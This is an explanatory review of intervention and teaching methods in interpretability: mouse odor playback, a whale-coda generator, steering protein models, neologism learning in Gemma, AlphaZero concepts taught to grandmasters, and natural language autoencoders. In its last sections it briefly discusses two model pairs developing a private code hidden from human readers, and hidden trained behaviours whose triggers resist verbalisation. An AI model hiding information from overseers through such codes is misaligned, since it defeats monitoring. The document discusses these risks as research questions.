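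Earlier experiments with light had shown that mice can detect the activation of a single receptor type out of about 1,000 (*Illuminating odors*). *Perception of Odors Linked to Precise Timing in the Olfactory System* describes recording one mouse's response to the odorant ethyl butyrate and playing it back as a film of light on another mouse's olfactory bulb. Mice in that study could tell apart patterns whose timing differed by as little as 13 milliseconds (Weaver, 2014, *Distinguishing Odors with High Temporal Precision*). Chong's next step was to record the response to a real odor and reactivate the same cells. If a mouse trained on the real odor then responded to the light, the pattern would be enough to produce that smell.

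### Why the first spots count most

Part of the explanation may lie in the bulb. In *Rapid temporal processing in the olfactory bulb underlies concentration invariant odor identification*, Karadas, Gill and colleagues (2025) lit a single glomerulus for 10 milliseconds at different moments in a sniff, varying only the timing, and recorded the mitral and tufted cells connected to it. Without an odor, the cells responded about equally whenever the pulse came. When the mouse was smelling an odor that mainly activated other glomeruli, pulses that came more than about 30 milliseconds into the sniff had much less effect. The glomeruli that respond first apparently trigger inhibition that blocks the output of later ones. The first spots of light in an artificial odor may likewise weaken the effect of the last, although a few spots probably trigger less inhibition than an odor does.

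Early activity also identifies an odor more reliably than later activity. A stronger concentration activates more receptor types, but the earliest responses stay largely the same. In Karadas and colleagues' recordings, cells that responded to an odor at both high and low concentrations typically responded after 150 milliseconds, while those that responded at only one concentration typically took 210 milliseconds. An animal that relies on the first responses can therefore recognize an odor whether it is faint or strong. This is the idea behind primacy coding, in which the few most sensitive receptor types identify the odor. *The primacy model and the structure of olfactory space* cites evidence that animals tell two odors apart using roughly the first 100 milliseconds of a sniff.

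The training may have added to the effect. The patterns that the mice learned to reject were random, so most of them differed from the target from the first spot onward. A mouse could do well by attending only to the beginning of each pattern. Training mice to reject patterns that share the target's first three spots would show how much of the effect comes from the training.

### Sperm whale calls from a generative model

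Sperm whales communicate in codas, which are series of clicks that last less than two seconds. Biologists sort codas by the number and rhythm of the clicks, but they know little about what any coda means or which of its properties could carry meaning. In *Approaching an unknown communication system by latent space exploration and causal inference*, Beguš, Leban and Gero (2023) looked for properties that might carry meaning by intervening on a neural network that imitates the whales' codas.

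The network was trained on 2,209 recordings of the five most common types of whale coda. It has three parts. A generator turns 95 random numbers and five code numbers, or "bits", into sound. A second part learns to distinguish the generator's codas from real ones, which pushes the generator to imitate whales. A third learns to recover the five bits from the sound alone, which pushes the generator to give each bit an audible effect. Nobody specifies what the bits should stand for.

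After training, Beguš and colleagues varied one bit at a time from −1 to 12.5, beyond the training range of −1 to 1, and kept the others at zero. Within the training range, each bit affected several properties, but at higher values one main effect usually stood out. The researchers repeated the experiment with 2,500 sets of random numbers, using the same sets at every value of the bit, so that any consistent difference had to come from the bit. The table gives the average change in three properties for each unit added to a bit above the training range.

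| Bit | Number of clicks | Average frequency of the clicks | Variation in frequency within a coda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.08 | +129 | −10 |
| 1 | +0.08 | +11 | −10 |
| 2 | −0.09 | +5 | −31 |
| 3 | −0.04 | −9 | +21 |
| 4 | −0.08 | −15 | −22 |

Only bit 1 adds clicks, and it also makes them closer together and more regular. Real codas with many clicks tend to be more regular too, although the training data contained no codas with more than five clicks. Bit 0 has by far the largest effect on average frequency, and only bit 3 makes the clicks within a coda differ more in frequency.

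When the researchers trained a second network with six bits, bit 0 rather than bit 1 controlled the number of clicks. The numbering is arbitrary, as it is in SAE dictionaries, but anyone can match the two bits by their effects.

Biologists already used the number of clicks to classify codas, so that result served as a check on the method. They had not considered the clicks' frequencies important, but the intervention led Beguš and others to examine them in a later study of real codas. They found two patterns, which they compare to vowels and diphthongs in human speech.

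Changing the generator does not show that these properties mean anything to whales. A generator has to reproduce whatever varies in its training data, which could include differences that whales ignore, such as those between individual whales' bodies or between recording conditions. The later study shows that the patterns occur in real codas, but not that whales respond to them. The counterpart of Chong's experiment would be to play altered codas to whales and observe their behavior. A response would show that whales notice the change, but not what it means to them.

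The method also tests only properties that someone has thought to measure. Bits 2 and 4 have no identified role. They may do little, or they may control a property that no one measured.

### Steering protein models

Steering a model means raising or lowering a feature while the model runs. Setlur and colleagues removed features from a small version of ESM-2 that cannot produce a full structure. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (Parsan, Yang and Yang, 2025) used a 3-billion-parameter version that provides input to the structure predictor ESMFold.

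ESMFold normally draws on every layer of ESM-2, so the other layers might have masked a change to one. Parsan and colleagues therefore removed all layers except the last. With only that layer, the typical error on 17 test proteins was 2.9 ångströms, compared with 3.1 for the complete model and 15.1 with every layer removed. When an SAE's copy replaced the last layer, the error was 3.2 ångströms, so the copy evidently kept most of what ESMFold needs.

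They then steered a feature that correlated with how strongly residues repel water. Turning it down in myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle, increased the predicted surface area exposed to water by 31.5%. The predicted backbone shifted by 2.76 ångströms, which is within ESMFold's usual error.

Turning the feature down also made ESM-2 predict more water-attracting amino acids, which could have changed the predicted structure indirectly. But the exposed surface still increased when ESMFold received myoglobin's correct sequence, so the feature influences the predicted structure directly. Parsan and colleagues tested one feature, mainly on one property, and acknowledge that a simple probe for water repellence might have worked as well. Their result also shows what affects ESMFold's prediction rather than what determines myoglobin's real shape.

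In *FoldSAE*, Szymczak, Zarzecki and colleagues (2025) steered RFdiffusion, a model that designs new protein backbones by gradually removing noise. They bypassed the model's blocks one at a time and found that it could no longer make helices without one early block, so they trained an SAE at that block. They used classifiers to find features associated with helices. During design, they multiplied each feature that favored helices by 1 + λ and each one that opposed them by 1 − λ. The share of residues in helices rose steadily with λ, and the same method worked for strands and for exposed surface. Because they chose the features by known properties and changed many at once, the experiment demonstrates control over those properties but gives little evidence about any single feature.

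Changing an unnamed feature would be more revealing, and *PairSAE* (Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) describes some candidates. The researchers trained SAEs on Boltz-2, which predicts how a protein and a small molecule fit together and how tightly they bind. A linear model using 291 of the 16,384 features accounted for 53% of the variation in Boltz-2's predictions of binding strength. Most of the ten most informative features were active on the small molecule, where annotations are scarce, so the researchers could not match them to concepts. They left steering to future work, so these features might still turn out to be like f₂, correlated with the prediction but not involved in making it. Researchers could test this without naming a feature, by changing one, such as feature 2299, and checking whether the predicted binding strength changes.

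### Whether more interpretable SAEs steer better

If a good description and a strong effect usually went together, features without names would be poor candidates for steering. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in 90 SAEs, covering three language models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity.

For interpretability, they used the usual score of how well a feature's description predicts its activity. For steering, the researchers added the feature's direction to the model's activity while it wrote. A language model then rated the result from 0 to 2 on three counts: whether it expressed the described concept (C), followed the instruction (I) and read fluently (F). The steering score is their harmonic mean:

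score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a zero on any count makes the whole score zero.

Wang and colleagues compared all 4,005 pairs of SAEs to see whether the more interpretable one in each pair also steered better. It did in about 65% of pairs, which gives a Kendall's coefficient (the share of pairs in which the two scores agree minus the share in which they disagree) of 0.298. The coefficient was 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 features active at a time, but the link disappeared among those with several hundred.

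Even this modest link may be partly due to the scoring. Both scores depend on the description, so a wrong description also makes the steered text seem to lack the concept. A feature with no description cannot get a steering score.

The researchers next selected features by a measure that does not require describing them. They amplified each feature and recorded how much the probabilities of the model's most likely next words rose or fell. Steering with the selected features raised the average score from 0.133 to 0.328 in the smallest model, from 0.171 to 0.399 in the second and from 0.142 to 0.289 in the largest. The size of a feature's effect on these probabilities was therefore a useful guide to whether it could steer the model.

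Interpretability did not predict which SAEs gained most from the selection (−0.07, indistinguishable from zero). Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is irrelevant to the best steering features, but their result doesn't establish this, because they measured the gain as a percentage. If selection raises one SAE's steering score from 0.20 to 0.40 and another's from 0.10 to 0.25, the second gains more (150% against 100%), but the first still steers better. They also compared whole SAEs, so the result doesn't show whether an individual feature that is hard to describe can steer well.

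### Strong interventions and scattered effects

A large intervention can put a system into a state it never reaches on its own, and its behavior there may reveal little about normal operation. In RFdiffusion, designs failed more often once λ went beyond 0.4 in either direction. The whale generator's output grew noisier as the bits increased, and the click-counting program tended to pick evenly spaced clicks in uncertain cases, which could have made noisy codas look more regular than they were. Beguš and colleagues set the limit at 12.5 because their measurements were still consistent there, but the clearest effects appeared only outside the generator's training range.

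Testing several strengths helps because an effect that grows steadily from small changes within the normal range, as the share of helices did, is less likely to result from the system breaking down. Experimenters can also use only values that the feature takes on real inputs. Chong's team similarly modeled their light patterns on real activity.

Removing one feature at a time can miss features that matter. If a network's output is the larger of f₁ and f₂, and both equal 1, removing either one changes nothing. An experimenter who tests them separately would conclude that the network uses neither. Removing both changes the output, but the number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of features.

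Changing a feature can also have small effects on many outputs, or alter later features before it affects any output. *Structure, Not Sequence* addresses the second case by tracing how features in one block of ESMFold's folding module influence features in later blocks. The method raises the earlier features from zero to their actual strengths in small steps and adds up how much each contributes to a later feature. The researchers confirmed the resulting links by intervening in the running model. This places a feature in a causal network even if neither it nor its neighbors have names, though in this case a language model named them.

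### Where words come back

Researchers have to choose which effects to record, and that choice can bring human concepts back in. Szymczak and colleagues measured helices, and Beguš and colleagues measured frequencies they already knew how to compute. Chong's experiment depended least on such choices, because the mouse judged the altered pattern as a whole and the researchers did not have to specify what had changed about the smell.

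Similarly, amplifying a feature in a language model changes the probability of every possible next word, and a researcher can store those changes as a list of numbers. Correlating the lists for two features would show whether they have the same effect, much as RSA compares activity without naming it. Researchers could also use these correlations to match features between retrained SAEs by their effects instead of their directions. Each number corresponds to a word, but the researcher would not need to be able to read the words to make the comparison.

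Such a list does not show whether an effect is harmful. As in an audit, someone has to read the model's output, and they have to describe the effect to tell others what to look for.

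## Teaching experiments: passing machine concepts to people and new words to models

A researcher who finds an unfamiliar concept in a model can try to share it by describing it, giving it a new name or showing examples. Hewitt and colleagues favor new names. The title of their paper, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, makes the stronger claim that existing words are not enough.

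### Whether a new concept needs a new word

Hewitt and colleagues argue from two premises: people and machines use different concepts to make sense of the world, and understanding a machine means communicating across that difference. One objection to the first is that machines' concepts will become more like ours as models improve. They reply that the difference should grow once machines outperform people, because we don't know how to do what such machines do. That is plausible, but a machine might also outperform people by calculating faster with familiar concepts.

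From these premises they argue that new words would help in three ways. First, words are short, which makes concepts easier to combine. Without the word "house", there would be no "houseboat" or "courthouse". Second, words that survive tend to have a useful level of detail, general enough to use often and specific enough to be informative. Third, a new word discourages people from assuming that a machine's concept matches their own. Researchers found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and they called it the "sentiment neuron". A new name would have reminded people that the neuron's concept probably differs from the human idea of sentiment.

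These are good reasons to coin words, but they don't show that existing words are insufficient. Hewitt and colleagues grant that a long description might be enough, and that being able to refer to a concept is not the same as understanding it. Someone still has to explain the new word, either by describing the concept in existing words or by giving examples. The case for new words is therefore strongest where examples work better than any description.

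### Training one new word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, taught new words to Gemma 3 4B, a small language model from Google. A language model has an embedding for each word in its vocabulary as well as for whole texts. The method works as follows:

1. Add a new word w to the vocabulary, and start it off with the embedding of an unrelated word such as "single".
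2. Collect answers that show the concept, along with the model's ordinary answers to the same questions. To get short answers, for example, the researchers told a stronger model to be as concise as possible.
3. Put the request "Give me a w answer" after each question.
4. Adjust the embedding of w until the answers that show the concept become more probable, both in absolute terms and relative to the ordinary answers.

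Every other weight stays fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before on prompts without w. The new word can therefore only elicit abilities that the model already has.

The researchers trained words for seven simple concepts, using 700 questions for each, and tested them on 100 new questions. They scored each word by how far it moved the answers from ordinary ones toward the training examples:

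share of gap closed = (result − ordinary answers) / (training examples − ordinary answers)

Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples for one-sentence answers averaged 1.2. A word that produced two-sentence answers would close 98% of the gap between those averages ((2 − 42.9)/(1.2 − 42.9)).

### Asking the model what the word means

Hewitt and colleagues then asked Gemma what each word meant, although its training had included no definitions. They call this self-verbalization. Gemma's definition of the word for wrong answers was "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

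A model can make up such a description, so the researchers tested it with a method they call plug-in evaluation. They replaced the new word in the prompt with the description and measured whether it changed the answers in the same way the word did. They tried both single-word synonyms and longer descriptions, which another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compiled from Gemma's replies to twelve questions.

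| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

In an informal early experiment, Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym for the one-sentence word. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut Gemini's median answer from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that people see as unrelated but that has the expected effect on models. Both models come from Google, so they may have picked up the association from similar training data.

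Gemma's explanation of the synonym, that the new word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", was false. A description can therefore pass the plug-in test even when the reasoning behind it is wrong.

Some of the synonyms probably reflect the starting embedding. The word for frequent use of "like" started from "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "solitary", "lone" and "isolated". None of them closed more than 5% of the gap.

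Plug-in evaluation can show that a long description has the same measured effect as the new word, but not that it has the same meaning. To get wrong answers for training, the researchers had asked for factual errors and fatal flaws, but the description compiled from Gemma's replies recommended random words or strings of characters. It still closed 127% of the gap, because nonsense also counts as a wrong answer. Gemini could also have inferred a concept from the style of Gemma's replies, and the researchers suspect that this happened with "like".

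### Concepts that people could already name

All seven concepts began as English instructions, which made the descriptions easy to check but meant that the experiment mainly taught human concepts to a model. Five more concepts from a benchmark, such as references to islands, were also easy to name.

A harder concept was "likely" answers, those to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than a reference answer. People can define this concept but can't easily recognize an example. The new word produced likely answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the researchers put five examples in the prompt. This shows that a word can steer a model's answers toward a concept people can't easily recognize, but not that the model can explain the concept to them.

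The earlier paper includes one attempt to learn a concept from a model. Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma score its own answers out of 5, then trained a new word on the contrast between the best and worst answers. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" or "extremely not" what the word meant, Gemma scored them 3.8 and 3.2 on average. Gemma refused a request for an "extremely not" tiramisu recipe, and refusals were often among its lowest-scoring answers, so the word gave a small clue to what Gemma scores as a bad answer.

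Researchers could use the same method on an SAE feature without a name. They would amplify the feature, collect the resulting answers, train a new word on them and ask the model to describe the word. Plug-in evaluation would still work because it compares the description's effect on the model with the word's. However, a machine-only synonym would also pass, and it would not help people understand the feature.

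For some purposes, a new word only has to work on the model. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) trains a word for an unwanted trait, uses it as the entire system prompt during fine-tuning, and removes it before people use the model.

### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero plays chess better than any person, and it learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts can be read from its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people lack and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

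They began with positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, since these were likely to involve ideas learned late in training. AlphaZero chooses moves by searching through possible continuations. For each position, the researchers took the continuation it preferred and some weaker ones, and recorded the network's activity at each step t, written z⁺ₜ for the preferred line and z⁻ₜ for a weaker one. They then looked for a concept vector v that satisfied

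v · z⁺ₜ > v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

while keeping |v₁| + |v₂| + … as small as possible. Suppose the activity of two neurons is (3, 1) in the preferred line and (1, 1) in the weaker one. Only the first neuron distinguishes the lines, so v would ignore the second. For plans that prevent something from happening, the inequality is reversed.

To test whether a concept was teachable, Schut and colleagues found other positions that satisfied the same inequalities. As the student, they chose an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of these positions. This requirement eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. The student improved more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

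To test for novelty, they recorded the network's activity on AlphaZero's games and on grandmasters' games, and tried to rebuild each concept vector from the main directions in each set:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

The researchers kept a concept only if this measure was positive for every number of directions they used, which removed another 27.1%. A positive value means that the concept is better represented in AlphaZero's games than in human ones. That doesn't prove it is new to people, because grandmasters may understand ideas they rarely play.

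### Teaching four grandmasters

The students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named the concepts or told the players which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

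| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% correct to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did the same on three and got worse on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept.

Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12 for that average, which seems too small. If scores change by whole puzzles, eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles have a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, and nearly half of the total comes from one player. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

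The grandmaster study also had no control group. The AI student's progress could be compared with the effect of random positions, but no grandmaster studied random positions from AlphaZero's games. The players might have improved just by learning to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players this strong already look for such moves.

### Whether the players learned a concept

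The final puzzles were new, so the grandmasters could not have solved them by memorizing moves. But they might have learned a general habit instead of the particular concepts. To find out, researchers could teach concept A to half of the players and concept B to the other half, then test everyone on both. If the players learned the concepts, each group should improve more on the concept it was taught. The test should also include positions where the concept seems to apply but an ordinary move is best, because understanding a concept includes knowing when it does not apply.

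One of the concepts shows how hard it is to say what the players learned. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster had moved it immediately. The pawn move weakens the black king, which makes a queen sacrifice work later. In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common, and that their description of the concept may oversimplify it. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. The grandmaster may have begun to learn a concept that nobody can state, or the improvement may have been luck.

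People also learn from machines without anyone extracting concepts. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites evidence that human Go players improved after AlphaGo by departing from traditional strategies. Concept vectors might speed up such learning by selecting better examples, but so far the only evidence that they do comes from the AI student.

People can also learn categories of smell from examples. Wine students can learn to recognize cork taint by sniffing spoiled wine, and an English speaker could try to learn the Jahai word *plʔeŋ* by smelling blood, raw fish and raw meat. As in chess, the test would be whether the learner applies the category correctly to new cases. But someone whose receptors do not distinguish two odors cannot learn a category that separates them, however many examples they smell.

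### Turning activity into text

Other researchers train models to describe activity in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start from two copies of a language model. One, the verbalizer, receives the activity h at a single word and writes a short text about it. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to recreate the activity as ĥ. Training reduces

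‖h − ĥ‖²

This is an autoencoder like an SAE, but it uses text instead of feature strengths. For three Claude models, the reconstructions explained 60–80% of the variance in the activity.

This formula doesn't require readable text, and in some early runs the verbalizer's output became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on texts in which another Claude model, given a passage, described what a language model might be thinking while reading it. They then penalized the verbalizer for departing from that style. The verbalizer writes in English because of this training, whether or not English is well suited to what the activity encodes.

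*Activation Oracles* (2025) instead trains models to answer questions about a model's internal activity, such as what language a text is in. Asking directly is convenient, but the answer may be a plausible guess. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that the answers are plain sentences that don't show how certain the model is.

### How researchers check the texts

The verbalizer's claims about the input are the easiest to check, and they often include invented details. For a passage about Korean historical records, it named a source that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more reliable when they described general themes rather than specifics, and when they recurred across neighboring words.

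A verbalizer and reconstructor that train together could also develop a private code. Paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the texts' ordinary meaning. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) adds a stricter check by also scoring texts with an independent reconstructor.

The descriptions may also repeat what anyone could infer from the input. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that for some tasks they provided nothing beyond the input. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) avoids this problem by using models that had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. When three such models read identical text, the verbalizer gave a different answer for each, so it must have used the models' activity.

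Researchers can intervene on the activity to test whether it has the effect that the text implies. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyming couplet, the verbalizer's text mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse in the text, turned both versions back into activity, and added the difference between them to the model's activity. The steering worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes.

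Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction alone can't show that a text is true. For example, a text might describe a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model's decision to soften bad news. The words alone may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activity, in which case the claim about a decision could be false without affecting the score.

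An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supports this argument. Deleting true claims from a text hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but deleting false claims related to the topic hurt more than deleting unrelated ones. A false claim can therefore still help reconstruction if it is close to the truth. All of these claims were about the input, and claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) limit the growth of invented details by training on the whole range of activity compatible with a text, not just a single reconstruction.

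### When no accurate sentence exists

These checks work best when researchers know what a good answer would be, such as the secret word or the rhyme. If the activity encodes a concept that has no words, the verbalizer still produces English. It will tend to describe the nearest familiar idea, which is the "bad lot" problem again, and the reconstructor may reward it for doing so.

The text may also leave the concept out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information is "unverbalizable", such as the trigger for a hidden behavior trained into a model. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) similarly distinguishes what the activity contains from what an oracle can express, and studies oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. A text can omit even information that has a simple name. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*,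 Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) built activity patterns for analogies by adding and subtracting the patterns for words. The resulting texts usually named the target of the analogy but rarely the subtracted word. If a text doesn't mention a concept, that is therefore weak evidence that the activity doesn't contain it.

A text that identifies a concept without describing it could still help people learn it. Šekrst and Geld recall the philosopher Saul Kripke's example of the stick in Paris that was once used to fix the length of a meter without describing that length. A researcher could similarly give a new word to a direction in a model's activity, then teach the word using inputs that score high and low on that direction. If people can then sort new inputs as the model does, they have learned at least part of the concept, even if they can't define it.
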